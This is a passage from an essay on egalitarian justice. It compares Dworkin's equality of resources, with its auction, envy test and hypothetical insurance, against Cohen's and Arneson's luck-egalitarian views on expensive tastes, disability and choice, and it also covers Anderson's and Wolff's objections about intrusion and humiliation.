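Suppose instead that C still wants only trees, but B comes to need twice as much land as A for the same enjoyment. The auction result doesn't change, because B still has only 100 shells and can still buy only 5 units. Making A's and B's enjoyment equal would require moving 33⅓ shells from A to B, leaving A with 3⅓ units and B with 6⅔.

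A ends up with 3⅓ units in both cases. Dworkin would accept A's loss when C starts bidding for land but not when B needs more land to be happy. In the first case A keeps an equal share of bidding power, which buys less because demand for land has risen. In the second A has to give up some of that share to satisfy B's taste. The auction therefore ensures only that nobody has more shells than anyone else, and doesn't protect people from the effects of what others want.

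A distribution can pass the envy test and still be unfair. If an official had burned nine of the ten trees before the sale, C would have had only one tree but still would not have envied anyone's land. Clayton notes that Dworkin treats the test as necessary but not sufficient for equality because it does not rule out this kind of arbitrariness. The auction does better because people can bid for everything on the island, and the price of each thing reflects what others would have given for it. In Pomona College's example, a tiny apartment in Manhattan is equal in value to a large ranch in Wyoming.

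The test also covers work. Suppose a nurse earns half as much as a banker. If she prefers her own job and pay to the banker's, she does not envy his bundle, and the difference in their incomes is not unjust to her. If she would prefer his but lacks the talent for banking, she does envy it. A theory that allowed the income difference in both cases would appeal only to people with marketable talents.

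### Insurance against bad luck

Even if everyone starts with an equal share, luck soon makes the shares unequal. A's crops fail while B's thrive, and A would now rather have B's bundle. Dworkin wants to correct for brute luck but not for option luck. If two people play the same casino game and one wins, the loser would rather have the winner's chips. But both had the same resources and took the same gamble, so Dworkin thinks they are still equal in the relevant sense.

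Insurance lets people turn brute luck into option luck. If A could have insured the crops on the same terms as B but preferred to spend the money on a trip, A has no claim in justice to a payout equal to B's, even if A later envies it.

Dworkin asks what insurance against a disability people would have bought if they had equal money and knew how common the disability was, but not whether they had it. He uses imagined insurance because nobody can buy real insurance against something that has already happened, such as being born with a disability. An auction cannot share out eyesight or quick wits either, because people cannot transfer them. Dworkin proposes collecting the premiums for the average policy through taxes and paying the benefits to people who have the disability.

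For example, suppose 10 people in a community of 1,000 are born with a condition that prevents them from earning a living. If the average person would have bought cover worth £20,000 a year, the community needs £200,000 a year, or £200 per person. The scheme works in much the same way for people whose talents command low wages.

Pomona College raises two objections. The first is that someone who never bought this imaginary insurance didn't take a gamble, so it is hard to see how the scheme can convert brute luck into option luck. A defender can reply that the imaginary purchase is only a way to work out how much help is fair, and doesn't require Dworkin to pretend that anyone took a risk. The second objection is harder to answer. If living decently with the condition costs £30,000 a year, but the average person would have chosen cheaper cover that pays £20,000, the payment will be £10,000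 too low. Clayton observes that Dworkin seems at first to have regarded the insurance payment as the minimum that justice demands, but was later content to say that justice demands no more. On the later view, the shortfall would not be an injustice.

Dworkin also refused to put people's labour up for auction. If everyone could bid for the working time of the talented, as they bid for land, a gifted surgeon's time would fetch a very high price, and she might have to spend nearly all her shells to keep any of it for herself. Dworkin thought this would enslave the talented. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this and argues that, by giving up the envy test here, Dworkin allows an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians cannot justify. But that dispute is about how much to compensate people for weak talents, and both sides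 can agree that talents and tastes should be treated differently.

### What belongs to the person

According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), Dworkin aims for shares that are "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", terms from his 1981 papers. He accepts people ending up with different amounts because some save and others spend, or because some prefer well-paid work and others do not, but not because some were born stronger, cleverer or richer.

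Dworkin separates the person from the person's circumstances. He counts convictions, ambitions and tastes as part of the person, and wealth, physical and mental powers, and disabilities as circumstances. In his view, people have a claim to compensation when their circumstances are worse than others', but they must pay for their ambitions and tastes out of their fair share.

Dworkin's division between a person and her circumstances does not depend on where a feature came from. Suppose a woman inherited a weak singing voice from her father and also picked up a love of singing from him, without choosing either. On Dworkin's view, her voice is one of her circumstances because it affects her ability to do what she wants. Her love of singing belongs to her as a person because it is part of what she wants.

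Dworkin makes an exception for cravings. These are tastes that people wish they did not have, because they get in the way of the life those people want and frustrate or even pain them when unsatisfied. He classes such tastes as handicaps. His example in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), which collects his papers on equality, is a person who finds tap water unbearable and has to drink bottled water. As Clayton relates the case, this person accepts that there is no good reason for the taste and would rather be rid of it. In principle, it is just to compensate him for the cost of the bottled water.

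Under this exception, whether a person bears the cost of a preference depends on whether he identifies with it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving in Dworkin's sense, but his willing addict, who is delighted with his condition, does not. A man who thinks bottled water tastes better and is glad he can tell the difference must buy it himself, even if he is physically no more able to enjoy tap water than the man who hates being fussy. Cohen objects that this puts too much weight on whether the man disowns his taste.

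Dworkin thought that people endorse the overwhelming majority of their expensive tastes, so the exception would rarely apply. Clayton notes that, for Dworkin, an endorsement counts only if the person's convictions formed in an appropriate way. Presumably the Berg lover, whose parents took her to the opera, would meet this condition, and Beth, whose dean had brainwashers give her a passion for philosophy overnight, would not.

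### Why people do not treat their own convictions as bad luck

In his reply to Cohen in *Sovereign Virtue*, Dworkin insisted that nobody is responsible for having brought about all of their own tastes. Louis decided to cultivate a taste for claret, but he did so because of a conviction he had not chosen, such as that a refined life is better than a plain one. If we trace any taste back far enough, we reach something the person simply found convincing or attractive.

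He therefore separates causal responsibility, which a person has for what she brought about, from consequential responsibility, which she has for what she should bear the cost of. Someone can have the second without the first. The Berg lover did not bring about her love of Berg, but Dworkin thinks she should still bear its cost.

Dworkin argues for this from the way people think about their own lives. Their tastes are usually tied to convictions about what is worth doing. The Berg lover thinks the music is marvellous and that her life would be poorer without it; she doesn't experience her taste as merely a craving to be relieved. In a passage that Clayton quotes, Dworkin says it would seem "bizarre" for someone to ask for pity or compensation because he had the bad luck to decide that he should help his friends, or that Mozart is more intriguing than hip-hop.

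Such a request is odd because people use their convictions and tastes to judge how well their lives are going. A man who thinks he should help his friends counts it as a success when he helps one, even if he has to give something up to do so. He could call the conviction a misfortune only by a standard he doesn't accept, such as how much enjoyment he would have had without it. If he did accept that standard, he would wish to be rid of the conviction, and it would then be more like the taste for bottled water.

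Dworkin makes a related point in his earlier criticism of equality of enjoyment. He grants that almost everyone values enjoyment, but says that hardly anyone pursues only enjoyment and that people value it to different degrees. Of two scholars who both value creative work, one may be willing to give up much more pleasure for it than the other. Making them equal in enjoyment would make them equal in something that one of them values much less than the other does.

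Clayton develops the argument with a case in which David and Michael have the same circumstances and at first the same ambition, to play football. Michael then acquires a discerning taste for cricket, which costs more, and his welfare declines. But he welcomes the change and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. Equality of welfare would require us to compensate Michael for something he regards as good luck.

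On Clayton's interpretation, Dworkin's argument doesn't depend on a theory of responsibility. Michael's taste for cricket may well be brute luck, but that doesn't make it bad luck. Someone could intelligibly say he was lucky to be incapable of preferring beer to champagne. We would therefore ask whether Michael is worse off than David before asking who is responsible for the difference. If Michael would not swap places with David, he is not worse off in a way that matters to justice, so there is nothing to compensate.

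The Berg lover might reply that she does care about enjoyment and gets less of it than her neighbour. Clayton would say that this leaves out part of what she wants, which is enjoyment from Berg, and that she has turned down the treatment that would have given her more enjoyment from something else. Dworkin does recognise that some people care only about enjoyment or about having their preferences satisfied, and he calls them "buzz addicts" and "tick addicts" respectively. A buzz addict likes opera only for the pleasure it gives him, and would gladly exchange it for a cheaper source of the same pleasure. He can claim that his expensive taste is a handicap, because it hinders his pursuit of the only thing he wants.

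This leaves a difficulty about people with mixed aims, which is most people. The Berg lover would rather keep her taste, on balance, but she may still regret spending so many evenings without music. In that respect she seems worse off than her neighbour. Clayton replies that some people with expensive tastes attach no weight to welfare, and that Dworkin regards comparisons of welfare as fundamentally irrelevant to justice. The first point doesn't apply to the Berg lover, who does care about enjoying herself. The second assumes what Dworkin set out to establish. Dworkin's argument is therefore convincing if she calls her taste a misfortune, but less so if she says she has missed out on something.

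### From private judgments to political claims

So far the argument concerns what people can sensibly say about their own lives. Dworkin needs a further step, because a government might have reason to measure something that citizens do not use to judge their own lives. He holds that political claims should be continuous with private judgments. Under this continuity test, people may cite as disadvantages "only what we treat in the same way in our own ethical life" (quoted in Clayton 2002, *Liberal Equality and Ethics*). Louis fails the test if he asks the government to treat his love of claret as a handicap while he organises his life around claret and would refuse to develop cheaper tastes.

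A defender of equality of welfare could reject the test. Officials need some common measure for deciding who gets what, and they might use enjoyment, just as an examiner uses marks without supposing that marks matter most in education. Dworkin dismisses this as a "made-for-politics" morality. He thinks citizens should be able to see themselves as joint authors of their community's decisions. Louis would find it hard to see himself that way if the government compensated him for a trait he regards as one of his best.

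Dworkin gives the test a deeper basis in his challenge model of ethics. On this model, a person lives well by responding in the right way to the right challenge, and part of the challenge is to work out for herself what makes a life valuable. She gains nothing from a project unless she identifies with it. When parents force a child to practise the piano, her playing can make her life better if she comes to be glad of it, but not if she goes on thinking it worthless. The right challenge also includes having a just share of resources, so a person who has more than her share does not necessarily live better.

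Clayton doubts that this foundation is adequate. Suppose a government is convinced that religious lives rest on false beliefs. If its politics should follow from its ethics, it might treat a religious upbringing as a disadvantage and offer believers help to leave their faith, perhaps by subsidising secular societies. The believers would not regard their faith as a disadvantage, so treating it as one would conflict with the continuity test. Dworkin answers that governments should rely only on abstract ethical claims, such as the claim that it matters how people's lives go, and not on concrete claims about which lives are good. But the challenge model does not make all concrete claims irrelevant, because Dworkin also thinks a person does better to pursue something worthwhile than something worthless.

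Dworkin denied that his theory of equality depended on the challenge model. He thought two less controversial principles were enough: that it matters equally how each person's life goes, and that each person has a special responsibility for her own life. Clayton suggests a political defence instead. Citizens disagree about what makes a life good, and any official list of benefits will include things that some of them do not want. If each person can cite only what she regards as a lack, people with very different convictions can accept the same rule. This more modest argument gives someone who rejects Dworkin's ethics a reason to adopt his test. The test has a practical drawback, because officials can check a person's income much more easily than whether she would exchange her tastes for someone else's.

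The test also makes a person's claims depend on when we ask. Clayton imagines a man who, when he was young, saw little value in money and chose not to work hard for it. He later rejects those convictions and envies people with good careers and large incomes. He now prefers their bundles to his own, so by the envy test he is worse off. Yet others may reasonably hesitate to compensate him if his earlier convictions did not come from ignorance, poverty or prejudice. Clayton accepts that responsibility for past conduct may settle such a case. If so, present endorsement cannot be the only thing that determines who pays.

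The Berg lover's case is simpler because she has endorsed her taste for thirty years. She could still accept the taste and complain only about the price of tickets, which would be lower if more people liked Berg. Dworkin replies, in another passage that Clayton quotes, that other people's preferences are "among the facts that fix what it is fair or unfair" for her to have, rather than resources for her to have a share of. If A cannot demand extra shells when C starts bidding for land, the Berg lover cannot demand cheaper tickets on the grounds that too few of her neighbours want to hear *Wozzeck*.

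## Cohen: people bear only the costs that reflect their choices

Cohen thought the Berg lover could fairly complain about the price of her tickets, because she chose neither her taste nor what it costs. He thought egalitarians should object to this bad luck just as they object when weak legs leave someone worse off.

Cohen thinks the main aim of egalitarians is to stop exploitation (taking unfair advantage of people) and brute luck from affecting what people have. He thinks Dworkin shares this aim but is wrong to base compensation on the distinction between resources and preferences. Cohen would instead compensate people for any disadvantage they did not choose, whether it lies in their resources or their preferences. Both would refuse to pay for Louis's claret, Dworkin because it is an expensive taste and Cohen because Louis chose to develop it.

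Cohen's theory can be more generous to people with expensive tastes, but he also denies help to a man whose powers are feeble because he recklessly failed to develop them. Cohen sees no moral difference between this man and someone who irresponsibly acquires an expensive taste.

### Equal opportunity for welfare

Cohen formed his criticisms of Dworkin independently, but he credits Richard Arneson with showing him the positive view they implied. Arneson argued in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989) that people should have equal opportunities for welfare and then live with the results of their choices.

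Arneson defines welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after thinking calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. He allows for preferences too firmly fixed to change. Suppose a man is incurably fond of cheap thrills, though on reflection he would rather be someone who enjoys poetry. A friend who wants only to make his birthday go well should bring him jug wine rather than a volume of Shelley.

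Arneson rejects equality of welfare because people who start out equal can end up unequal through their own choices. Two people may gamble for high stakes, leaving one rich and the other poor. One person may look after her own interests while another devotes himself to saving the whales, or one may cultivate an expensive preference while another does not. They may have done nothing wrong, but Arneson thinks it would be inappropriate to insist on making them equal again.

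To compare opportunities, he imagines a decision tree for each person that branches wherever she has a choice. Each path is a possible life, and we estimate how much welfare she could expect from it. Two people have equivalent options if their best paths are worth the same, their second-best paths are worth the same, and so on down to the worst.

Suppose two school-leavers each have three paths open to them, worth 80, 60 and 30 units of welfare. If one takes the best path and the other takes the worst, the 50-unit difference is not an injustice. But if the second school-leaver's best path had been worth only 50, she would have a complaint even if she had taken it.

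Equal decision trees are not enough, because some people are worse than others at seeing their options, choosing sensibly among them or sticking to a plan. Arneson therefore requires at least one of three conditions: people are equally able to handle their options, better options make up for weaker abilities, or people are responsible for their own weaknesses. In a 1995 postscript, he gives the example of guardrails at cliff edges in national parks, which may save inattentive visitors but do nothing for alert and careful ones.

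The postscript also corrects Arneson's earlier claim that, once people have equal opportunity, any later inequality results from factors within their control. Two people can have equal prospects and make equally prudent choices, and lightning can still strike only one of them. Arneson also discusses a case from the philosopher Brian Barry, in which nurses in a very unequal society secretly shuffle newborn babies so that every child has the same chance of going home with a rich family. Everyone's prospects are then equal at birth, but Arneson thinks the society is still far from just.

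Arneson considers a strict version of his principle, under which everyone who behaves as prudently as we could reasonably expect ends up with the same welfare. This version deals with the lightning, but it would also count the result of a voluntary bet between two well-informed gamblers as unequal opportunity. He calls the choice between the versions "a tricky matter" and doesn't settle it.

Cohen later had similar doubts about whether choosing a risk makes its outcome just, as Miller recounts in *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), Cohen worried that inequalities from option luck might prevent people from living together as a community, and said he did not know whether it would be unjust to forbid the transactions that produce them. In another late essay he wondered whether luck egalitarianism was paradoxical, because whatever people do with their fair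 shares is bound to produce a distribution "flecked by luck". The Berg lover's claim doesn't depend on how that question is settled, because she took no gamble.

### Why Cohen adds resources to welfare

Cohen thinks Arneson's principle is better than equality of welfare but still too narrow. He asks us to imagine a man with paralysed legs who needs an expensive wheelchair. Egalitarians would want to give him one without first asking how unhappy his paralysis makes him.

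Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, is happy, and his cheerful disposition also gives him abundant opportunity for happiness. If only opportunity for welfare mattered, he might have no claim to a wheelchair. Cohen rejects this conclusion. He allows that others might come first if Tim were surrounded by able-bodied people who were miserable and could be cured, but he denies that happiness alone defeats Tim's claim.

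A defender of welfare could reply that officials give wheelchairs to disabled people without checking how they feel only because disability usually makes people unhappy and checking each case would cost too much. Cohen is not persuaded, because this gives us no reason to help someone we know is as happy as Tim. Arneson gives a better reply in his postscript, where he says his conception of welfare is objective, meaning that a person's actual beliefs and desires do not settle how well his life is going. Someone can be content while lacking important parts of a good life, so Tim may have low welfare although he is happy. This defends the principle, but it also brings "welfare" closer to what Cohen wanted to add.

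Cohen gives his disabled man a further misfortune. The man can move his arms better than most people can, but he suffers severe pain afterward. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain. Cohen is sure that egalitarians would want the man to have it, even if it cost as much as the wheelchair.

Cohen uses the case to distinguish what is difficult for a person from what is costly. He would find it very difficult to carry a passenger to Heathrow on his bicycle, but it would cost him little if he liked a challenge and had the day free. Writing someone a cheque for £500 is easy but costly. Moving his arms is likewise easy for the man but costly, because of the pain.

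Cohen argues that equality of resources cannot properly explain why the man should have the medicine. One could say that he lacks a resource, the capacity to avoid pain. Cohen replies that anyone who says this is really concerned with the man's opportunity for welfare and is only describing it in the language of resources.

A supporter of Dworkin might answer that pain obstructs most plans, so being prone to it counts as one of a person's circumstances. Cohen concedes that the man in his example often decides not to move his arms when other people would move theirs. But the supporter's answer accounts only for what the pain stops him from doing, not for the pain itself when he moves his arms anyway. Arthritis, a more ordinary case, makes movement both difficult and painful, and it would be odd for egalitarians to care only about the difficulty. Cohen also thinks that part of the reason to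 help poor people in Britain with their winter electricity bills is simply that the cold makes them uncomfortable.

He therefore proposes equal access to advantage, which covers both welfare and resources. On this view, inequalities in advantage are unjust unless they reflect people's choices. He prefers "access" to "opportunity" because we don't normally say that a weak or slow-witted person has fewer opportunities than a strong or clever one. Such a person may have the same opportunities but be less able to use them. For Cohen, having access to something requires both the opportunity and the capacity to get it.

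Cohen admits that he can't say systematically what counts as an advantage. He calls its mixed contents "unlovely" and hopes that someone will find a more fundamental measure. Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, agrees that the content of advantage never became clear. She suggests that he could have accepted an untidy measure if it was the most plausible one, because he thought inconvenience was no reason to abandon an argument. But the untidiness makes it hard to compare people. Suppose one person is cheerful and cannot walk, and another can walk but is always in low spirits. Each has a claim under Cohen's theory, but the theory doesn't determine which of them is worse off overall.

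Cohen decides whether someone with a disadvantage has a claim on others by asking whether she could have avoided it and whether she could overcome it now. If she could have avoided it, she has no claim. If she couldn't have avoided it but could overcome it now, others should help pay for her to do so. They owe her compensation for living with it only if overcoming it would cost more than compensating her.

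Arneson takes a similar view of preferences. He thinks no one's preferences developed entirely through factors within their control. But a person can sometimes change a preference now, at some cost. In that case, he thinks egalitarians can compensate her up to the point where she could reach the same welfare as others by taking suitable steps herself.

### Paul's photography and Fred's fishing

Cohen and Dworkin differ most clearly in practice when someone has an expensive taste he did not choose. Cohen describes Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. At current prices Fred can fish as much as he likes, but Paul can't afford to take photographs. Paul's life is much less pleasant as a result, and perhaps less meaningful. He hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it.

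Suppose Paul and Fred each have £60 a month for leisure, and a month's fishing costs £50 while a month's photography costs £150. On Dworkin's view, neither has a complaint. They have equal means, and Paul can afford to go fishing as easily as Fred can, so Paul doesn't prefer Fred's bundle to his own. Cohen thinks it doesn't help Paul that he could go fishing. He would subsidise Paul's photography, as governments already subsidise community leisure facilities. He recognises that his theory therefore gives market prices a smaller role than Dworkin's does.

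If Fred's taxes help pay for the subsidy, he has a little less to spend on fishing because Paul's hobby costs more. Dworkin thinks nobody should have to bear such a loss for someone else's taste. Cohen answers that the present arrangement is not neutral between them, because it makes Paul bear a loss for which he is no more responsible than Fred is.

Cohen thinks Dworkin's own remarks about work support this answer. In one of Dworkin's examples, Adrian has a satisfying job and Claude does not, because other people want to buy what Adrian enjoys producing but not what Claude would enjoy producing. Dworkin counts Claude's lack of a satisfying job as a ground for redistribution, apart from any difference in their incomes. Suppose Adrian also enjoys fishing and Claude prefers photography, and fishing tackle is cheap only because enough people fish for manufacturers to produce it on a large scale.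 Adrian then has satisfying leisure, as well as satisfying work, because of what other people want. Cohen finds it absurd to compensate Claude for his bad luck with work but not for his bad luck with leisure.

Michael Otsuka, in a thesis that Cohen discusses, suggested that Dworkin had merely made a slip when he counted a satisfying job as a resource. Cohen replies that Dworkin can't easily drop this claim, because his argument against auctioning people's labour depends on it. Dworkin argues that such an auction would lead talented people to envy the untalented their combination of work and income. This comparison counts a person's occupation as part of what they have.

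Cohen also finds support in how Dworkin describes preferences. Dworkin says that people "decide what sorts of lives to pursue", and elsewhere that they decide what sorts of lives they *want*, as if these were the same. Cohen points out that people normally choose which career to pursue but don't always choose which career to prefer. Paul decided to buy a camera, but he never decided to find photography more absorbing than fishing. In *Why Liberals Should Care about Equality*, Dworkin writes that we should ask which parts of a person's economic position flow from choice. Cohen agrees, and thinks the distinction between preferences and resources seems convincing only because it looks like a distinction between what people choose and what they don't.

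This is a fair criticism of those passages, but it doesn't answer Dworkin's later argument that people can't sensibly regard their own convictions as bad luck. That argument doesn't assume that people choose their convictions, so Cohen needs a separate reason to think that identifying with a taste doesn't make a person responsible for its cost.

### Four objections to asking whether people disown their tastes

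Dworkin makes an exception for cravings, the tastes people wish they did not have. On Cohen's reading, the exception might be justified because such a taste causes frustration or pain, or because the person doesn't identify with it. Cohen thinks Dworkin can't appeal to the frustration or pain, since his theory ignores differences in welfare. The remaining justification is disidentification, and Cohen has four objections to using it as the test.

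Some people don't reflect enough to have any view about their cravings. Frankfurt's wanton addict, for instance, has no preference about whether he acts on his craving or his aversion. He does not disown the craving, so by Dworkin's test he has no claim, although a more reflective addict who disowned the same craving would. Cohen thinks it unfair to withhold help from someone because he doesn't reflect enough. Dworkin could perhaps reply that the test is whether the addict would disown the craving if he thought about it. But then the test would depend on a guess about an attitude the addict may never have, rather than on what he identifies with.

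Cohen's more important objection concerns people like Paul, who may be happy to love photography. A person who loves a kind of music that is hard to obtain may also regret that it is expensive without wishing he loved something else. Cohen says that in a perfect world this person might have chosen the same taste, but would also have chosen for it to be cheap. Such a person can take responsibility for having the taste while denying responsibility for how much it costs to satisfy.

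Arneson illustrates the same point with two badly off native tribes whose members receive a government subsidy. One uses a psychedelic made from the peyote cactus in its traditional ceremonies, and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus in similar rituals. The price of the psychedelic rises sharply, while the drink stays cheap. Arneson thinks members of the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy and still wholeheartedly identify with their religion. He is surely right that asking wouldn't show them to be insincere. But the case is persuasive partly because the tribes are poor and the government has already accepted a duty to support them. If both tribes were rich, it would be less obvious that the price rise gave the first a claim on anyone else.

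Dworkin answers all these people that a fair share depends partly on what others want, so nobody has a separate claim to favourable prices. To adopt Cohen's view, we have to reject that answer, not just notice that people can love something and regret its price.

Cohen next objects that choice may explain our reaction to cravings better than disidentification does. If someone hates having a taste and still has it, this suggests he can't help it. Cohen imagines that a wise teacher had warned the music lover not to cultivate this interest because it would frustrate him, and he suspects Dworkin would then be less sympathetic. He also compares two people who have the same expensive interest and can't now get rid of it. One decided to develop it knowing what it would cost, while the other acquired it without realizing. Cohen thinks that others might help the first person out of charity, but that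 the second has a claim to help as a matter of justice.

These cases support the view that choosing a taste can remove a claim to help with it, but they leave open whether endorsing a taste can do so too. The person who was warned may lose his claim because he chose his taste, and the Berg lover may have no claim because she endorses hers. To rule this out, Cohen needs a case in which only endorsement varies.

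Cohen uses an example of free therapy to try to show that identifying with a taste matters only as evidence of choice. Suppose someone innocently acquired an expensive taste, and an inexpensive, harmless treatment would rid him of it. If he accepts the treatment, Cohen thinks equality requires others to provide it, whether he gives up the taste with pure relief or with some regret. The regretful patient is owed the treatment even though he partly identifies with his taste.

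This conclusion is too strong, because both patients accept the treatment. The regretful patient may be sorry to lose the taste, but on balance he would rather be without it, so he doesn't endorse it in the sense that matters here. Dworkin can agree that both should have the therapy.

The Berg lover is a better test because she refuses the therapy. She could overcome her disadvantage at no cost to herself, so under Cohen's own rule she seems to have no claim to compensation for keeping it. Cohen acknowledges this problem and argues that she may still be entitled to help, because she would choose to keep the taste but would not choose for it to be expensive.

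### A gloomy disposition

Some traits are hard to classify as either preferences or resources. Cohen asks whether cheerfulness belongs to the person or to her circumstances under Dworkin's distinction between the two. It isn't a belief about what makes a life successful, so it should be one of her circumstances. But Dworkin also describes circumstances as powers and incapacities, and cheerfulness is not quite a power. Although it often helps people pursue their goals, they don't exercise it in doing so. It is a disposition that lets cheerful people get more welfare than others from the same things.

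Cohen thinks the mismatch with "powers" is a small problem. The larger one is that cheerfulness is valuable mostly for reasons other than helping people succeed, such as making failure less sad. Suppose two novelists write equally well, work equally hard and get the same number of rejections. One shrugs them off and the other is miserable for weeks. Dworkin could compensate the miserable novelist to the extent that her gloom stopped her from writing, but it doesn't, and she is still much worse off.

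When Cohen raised the problem with him, Dworkin suggested that gloominess was a borderline case. He thought it best to ask whether a person would have insured against turning out gloomy, and to compensate her if so.

Cohen finds the suggestion attractive but thinks it undermines Dworkin's theory. In Dworkin's main use of imaginary insurance, people know their tastes and ambitions, but someone deciding whether to insure against gloom must not know part of her own temperament. Cohen asks why, if we can consider what cover she would have bought without knowing whether she was gloomy, we can't also consider what cover she would have bought against ending up with tastes that happen to be expensive.

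Dworkin could answer that people want to be rid of gloom but not of their tastes. That difference is real, but it depends on endorsement rather than on the insurance test, since a person can insure against anything that might leave her worse off. In Cohen's view, the test is appealing because people insure against luck, which suggests that luck is what egalitarians care about.

Cohen's own theory gives the gloomy novelist a claim because she didn't choose her temperament and it lowers her welfare. Her claim may be for counselling, or for priority when others distribute something that would cheer her up. But Cohen admits that it is often very hard to say whether grumpy people can help being grumpy, so her claim depends on something that perhaps nobody knows.

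### How much of a choice must it be?

If people must bear only the costs that reflect their choices, a theory of justice needs an account of genuine choice, which Dworkin's distinction between preferences and resources doesn't require. Cohen accepts that his view may leave political philosophy "up to our necks in the free will problem", but he says this is tough luck and no reason to stop following the argument.

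Arneson notes that if hard determinism is true, so that causes outside people's control settle everything they do and nobody is responsible for anything, then equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equality of welfare. Cohen's theory would change in much the same way. No inequality would reflect a genuine choice, so Louis would have as good a claim to claret as the paralysed man has to his wheelchair. Cohen could then no longer answer the objection about expensive tastes by appealing to choice.

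Cohen also has a more reassuring reply. A choice can be more or less genuine, depending partly on how much relevant information the person had, so he doesn't need to sort choices into genuine ones and false ones. On this view, the more information she had, the less she can complain about the result, and we can compensate her to the extent that her disadvantage doesn't reflect genuine choice.

Suppose a taste costs its holder an extra £400 a month, and we judge that three-quarters of this cost reflects genuine choice. On this approach, others should contribute the remaining £100. The three-quarters figure is made up, and Cohen gives no method for finding the real one. But because his approach allows for degrees of responsibility, it avoids the all-or-nothing treatment of effort that he criticised in Rawls.

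In this reply, Cohen says that no part of a person's situation is wholly due to genuine choice. If so, even Louis should get something towards his claret, since he didn't choose the upbringing or convictions that made him want a refined palate. Cohen doesn't draw this conclusion. He could accept it and say the amount would be small, but it is hard to reconcile with his unqualified statement that egalitarians don't finance tastes people choose to develop.

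Appealing to degrees of choice also doesn't answer a critic who doubts that choice can matter so much. Miller cites Samuel Scheffler's complaint that luck egalitarianism relies on an exaggerated metaphysical view of choice. If, as Galen Strawson argues, nobody has any responsibility of the required kind, there is nothing for the degrees to measure. A compatibilist can reply that well-informed and uncoerced choices are genuine enough, whatever caused them, and Cohen's remark about information fits this view. But if Cohen took this view, he would have to explain why the causes of choices don't matter, when he regards Paul's unchosen dislike of fishing as a reason to help him.

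### Intrusion and humiliation

To apply Cohen's theory case by case, officials would need detailed personal information, such as how much Paul enjoys photography and whether he could have learned to like fishing. Treating choice as a matter of degree makes the theory less vulnerable to metaphysical objections but more intrusive, because officials would also need to know how well informed Paul was when he bought his first camera.

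Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objects that luck egalitarianism makes "demeaning and intrusive" judgments about people's ability to take responsibility for their lives. She mentions Cohen's willingness to compensate people who are gloomy by temperament or who get bored with cheap hobbies and can enjoy only expensive ones. She thinks such proposals confirm conservative suspicions that egalitarians don't understand the limits of state power. She also complains that philosophers who focus on such people neglect those oppressed because of their race, sex or class.

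Anderson also objects to luck egalitarians' reason for helping people. She argues that they base people's claims on the inferiority of their lives, talents or personal qualities, and so treat them with "contemptuous pity". To show how this would feel, she imagines a State Equality Board that writes to people to explain their payments. According to TheCollector's *Elizabeth Anderson*, the board tells disabled people that their disabilities make their lives less worth living than those of normal people.

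Jonathan Wolff is more concerned with what people would have to reveal. In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998), he argues that fairness and respect are likely to conflict even in a society whose members accept egalitarian principles. Firth (2013) explains his objection in a reply, *What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* Untalented people would have to reveal their lack of talent to the state to get what fairness gives them, which would make them ashamed and undermine their self-respect. For example, a man who can't find work while jobs are plentiful might have to persuade an official that he had tried his best and that no employer thought him worth hiring.

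Ten years before Anderson's article, Cohen drew a distinction that bears on these objections. Some objections to a principle of equality show that it picks the wrong thing to make equal. Others show only that we shouldn't always enforce it, because doing so would damage something else we value. Suppose a man buys all his food at Fortnum's, the expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. If other people have to pay to keep his welfare level with theirs, he takes unfair advantage of them, so the case shows that equal welfare is the wrong aim. Now suppose a patient needs dialysis, and paying for it would lower everyone else's welfare a good deal. That loss may be a reason to limit what they pay, but it doesn't show that it would be more *equal* to leave the patient worse off.

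Cohen treats the invasiveness of surveillance, like the cost of dialysis, as a reason to limit equality. He makes only the weak claim that people should have access to advantage as equally as possible within whatever limits other values set, so he can accept that officials shouldn't interrogate Paul. This answers the complaint about intrusion well. A council could open a cheap public darkroom without asking who needs it or why, much as governments subsidise concert halls. But this solution is imprecise. Someone who deliberately took up photography last year would get the same discount as Paul, although Cohen thinks that person has no claim to it.

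The distinction also helps somewhat with Wolff's objection, since Wolff treats fairness and respect as separate values that can conflict. Cohen can say that his theory describes fairness correctly, and that respect sometimes gives us a reason to accept less fairness. Some philosophers would find this unsatisfying. According to Robeyns, Cohen later insisted that it is a mistake to build the demands of practice into fundamental theory, while others want a theory of equality to guide action from the start. If respect usually prevails, Cohen's theory may be true but give governments little guidance about whom to help.

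Other defenders of luck egalitarianism deny that the conflict would arise. Firth argues that people in an ideal egalitarian society wouldn't think less of anyone for lacking marketable talents, so those without them would have nothing shameful to reveal. Preda, in *Shameless luck egalitarians*, agrees about an ideal society, and adds that the shame people might still feel in a less than ideal one doesn't undermine egalitarian commitments. These replies are more convincing about talent than about some other traits that Cohen would compensate people for. People might stop admiring a high salary, but it is hard to imagine that they would stop caring whether others find them dull or bad-tempered.

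The distinction doesn't answer Anderson's objection to the reason for giving help. Even if the Board knew everything without having to ask, it would still be paying people because their lives were worse than other people's, and she thinks paying them for that reason is incompatible with treating them as equals. She is therefore objecting to Cohen's account of what equality is, not to how far we should pursue it. By his own classification, he has to show that she is wrong and can't set the objection aside as a problem about enforcement.

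He could reply that we don't insult people by recognising their bad luck, but this reply works better for some people than for others. We could write to Paul that he will receive a discount because cameras cost more than fishing rods, without implying that anything is wrong with him. The same is true of the Berg lover, who complains about the price of tickets. It would be much harder to write respectfully to a woman that she will receive a payment because she has a gloomy temperament, even if this were true and she would have asked for the money herself.

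Anderson's own view, democratic equality, avoids such letters. Under it, citizens guarantee one another the social conditions of freedom but collectively provide only a limited range of goods, and each person is responsible for anything else she wants. Paul would presumably have to buy his own camera. Robeyns thinks it is too early to conclude that we must choose between the two kinds of theory, since an account of fair shares like Cohen's could be part of a wider account of how citizens should treat one another. If so, Anderson's concerns might limit the reasons officials may give people for helping them. Paul could still have a claim to his discount, because that claim rests on the price of photography and doesn't require anyone to judge him inferior.

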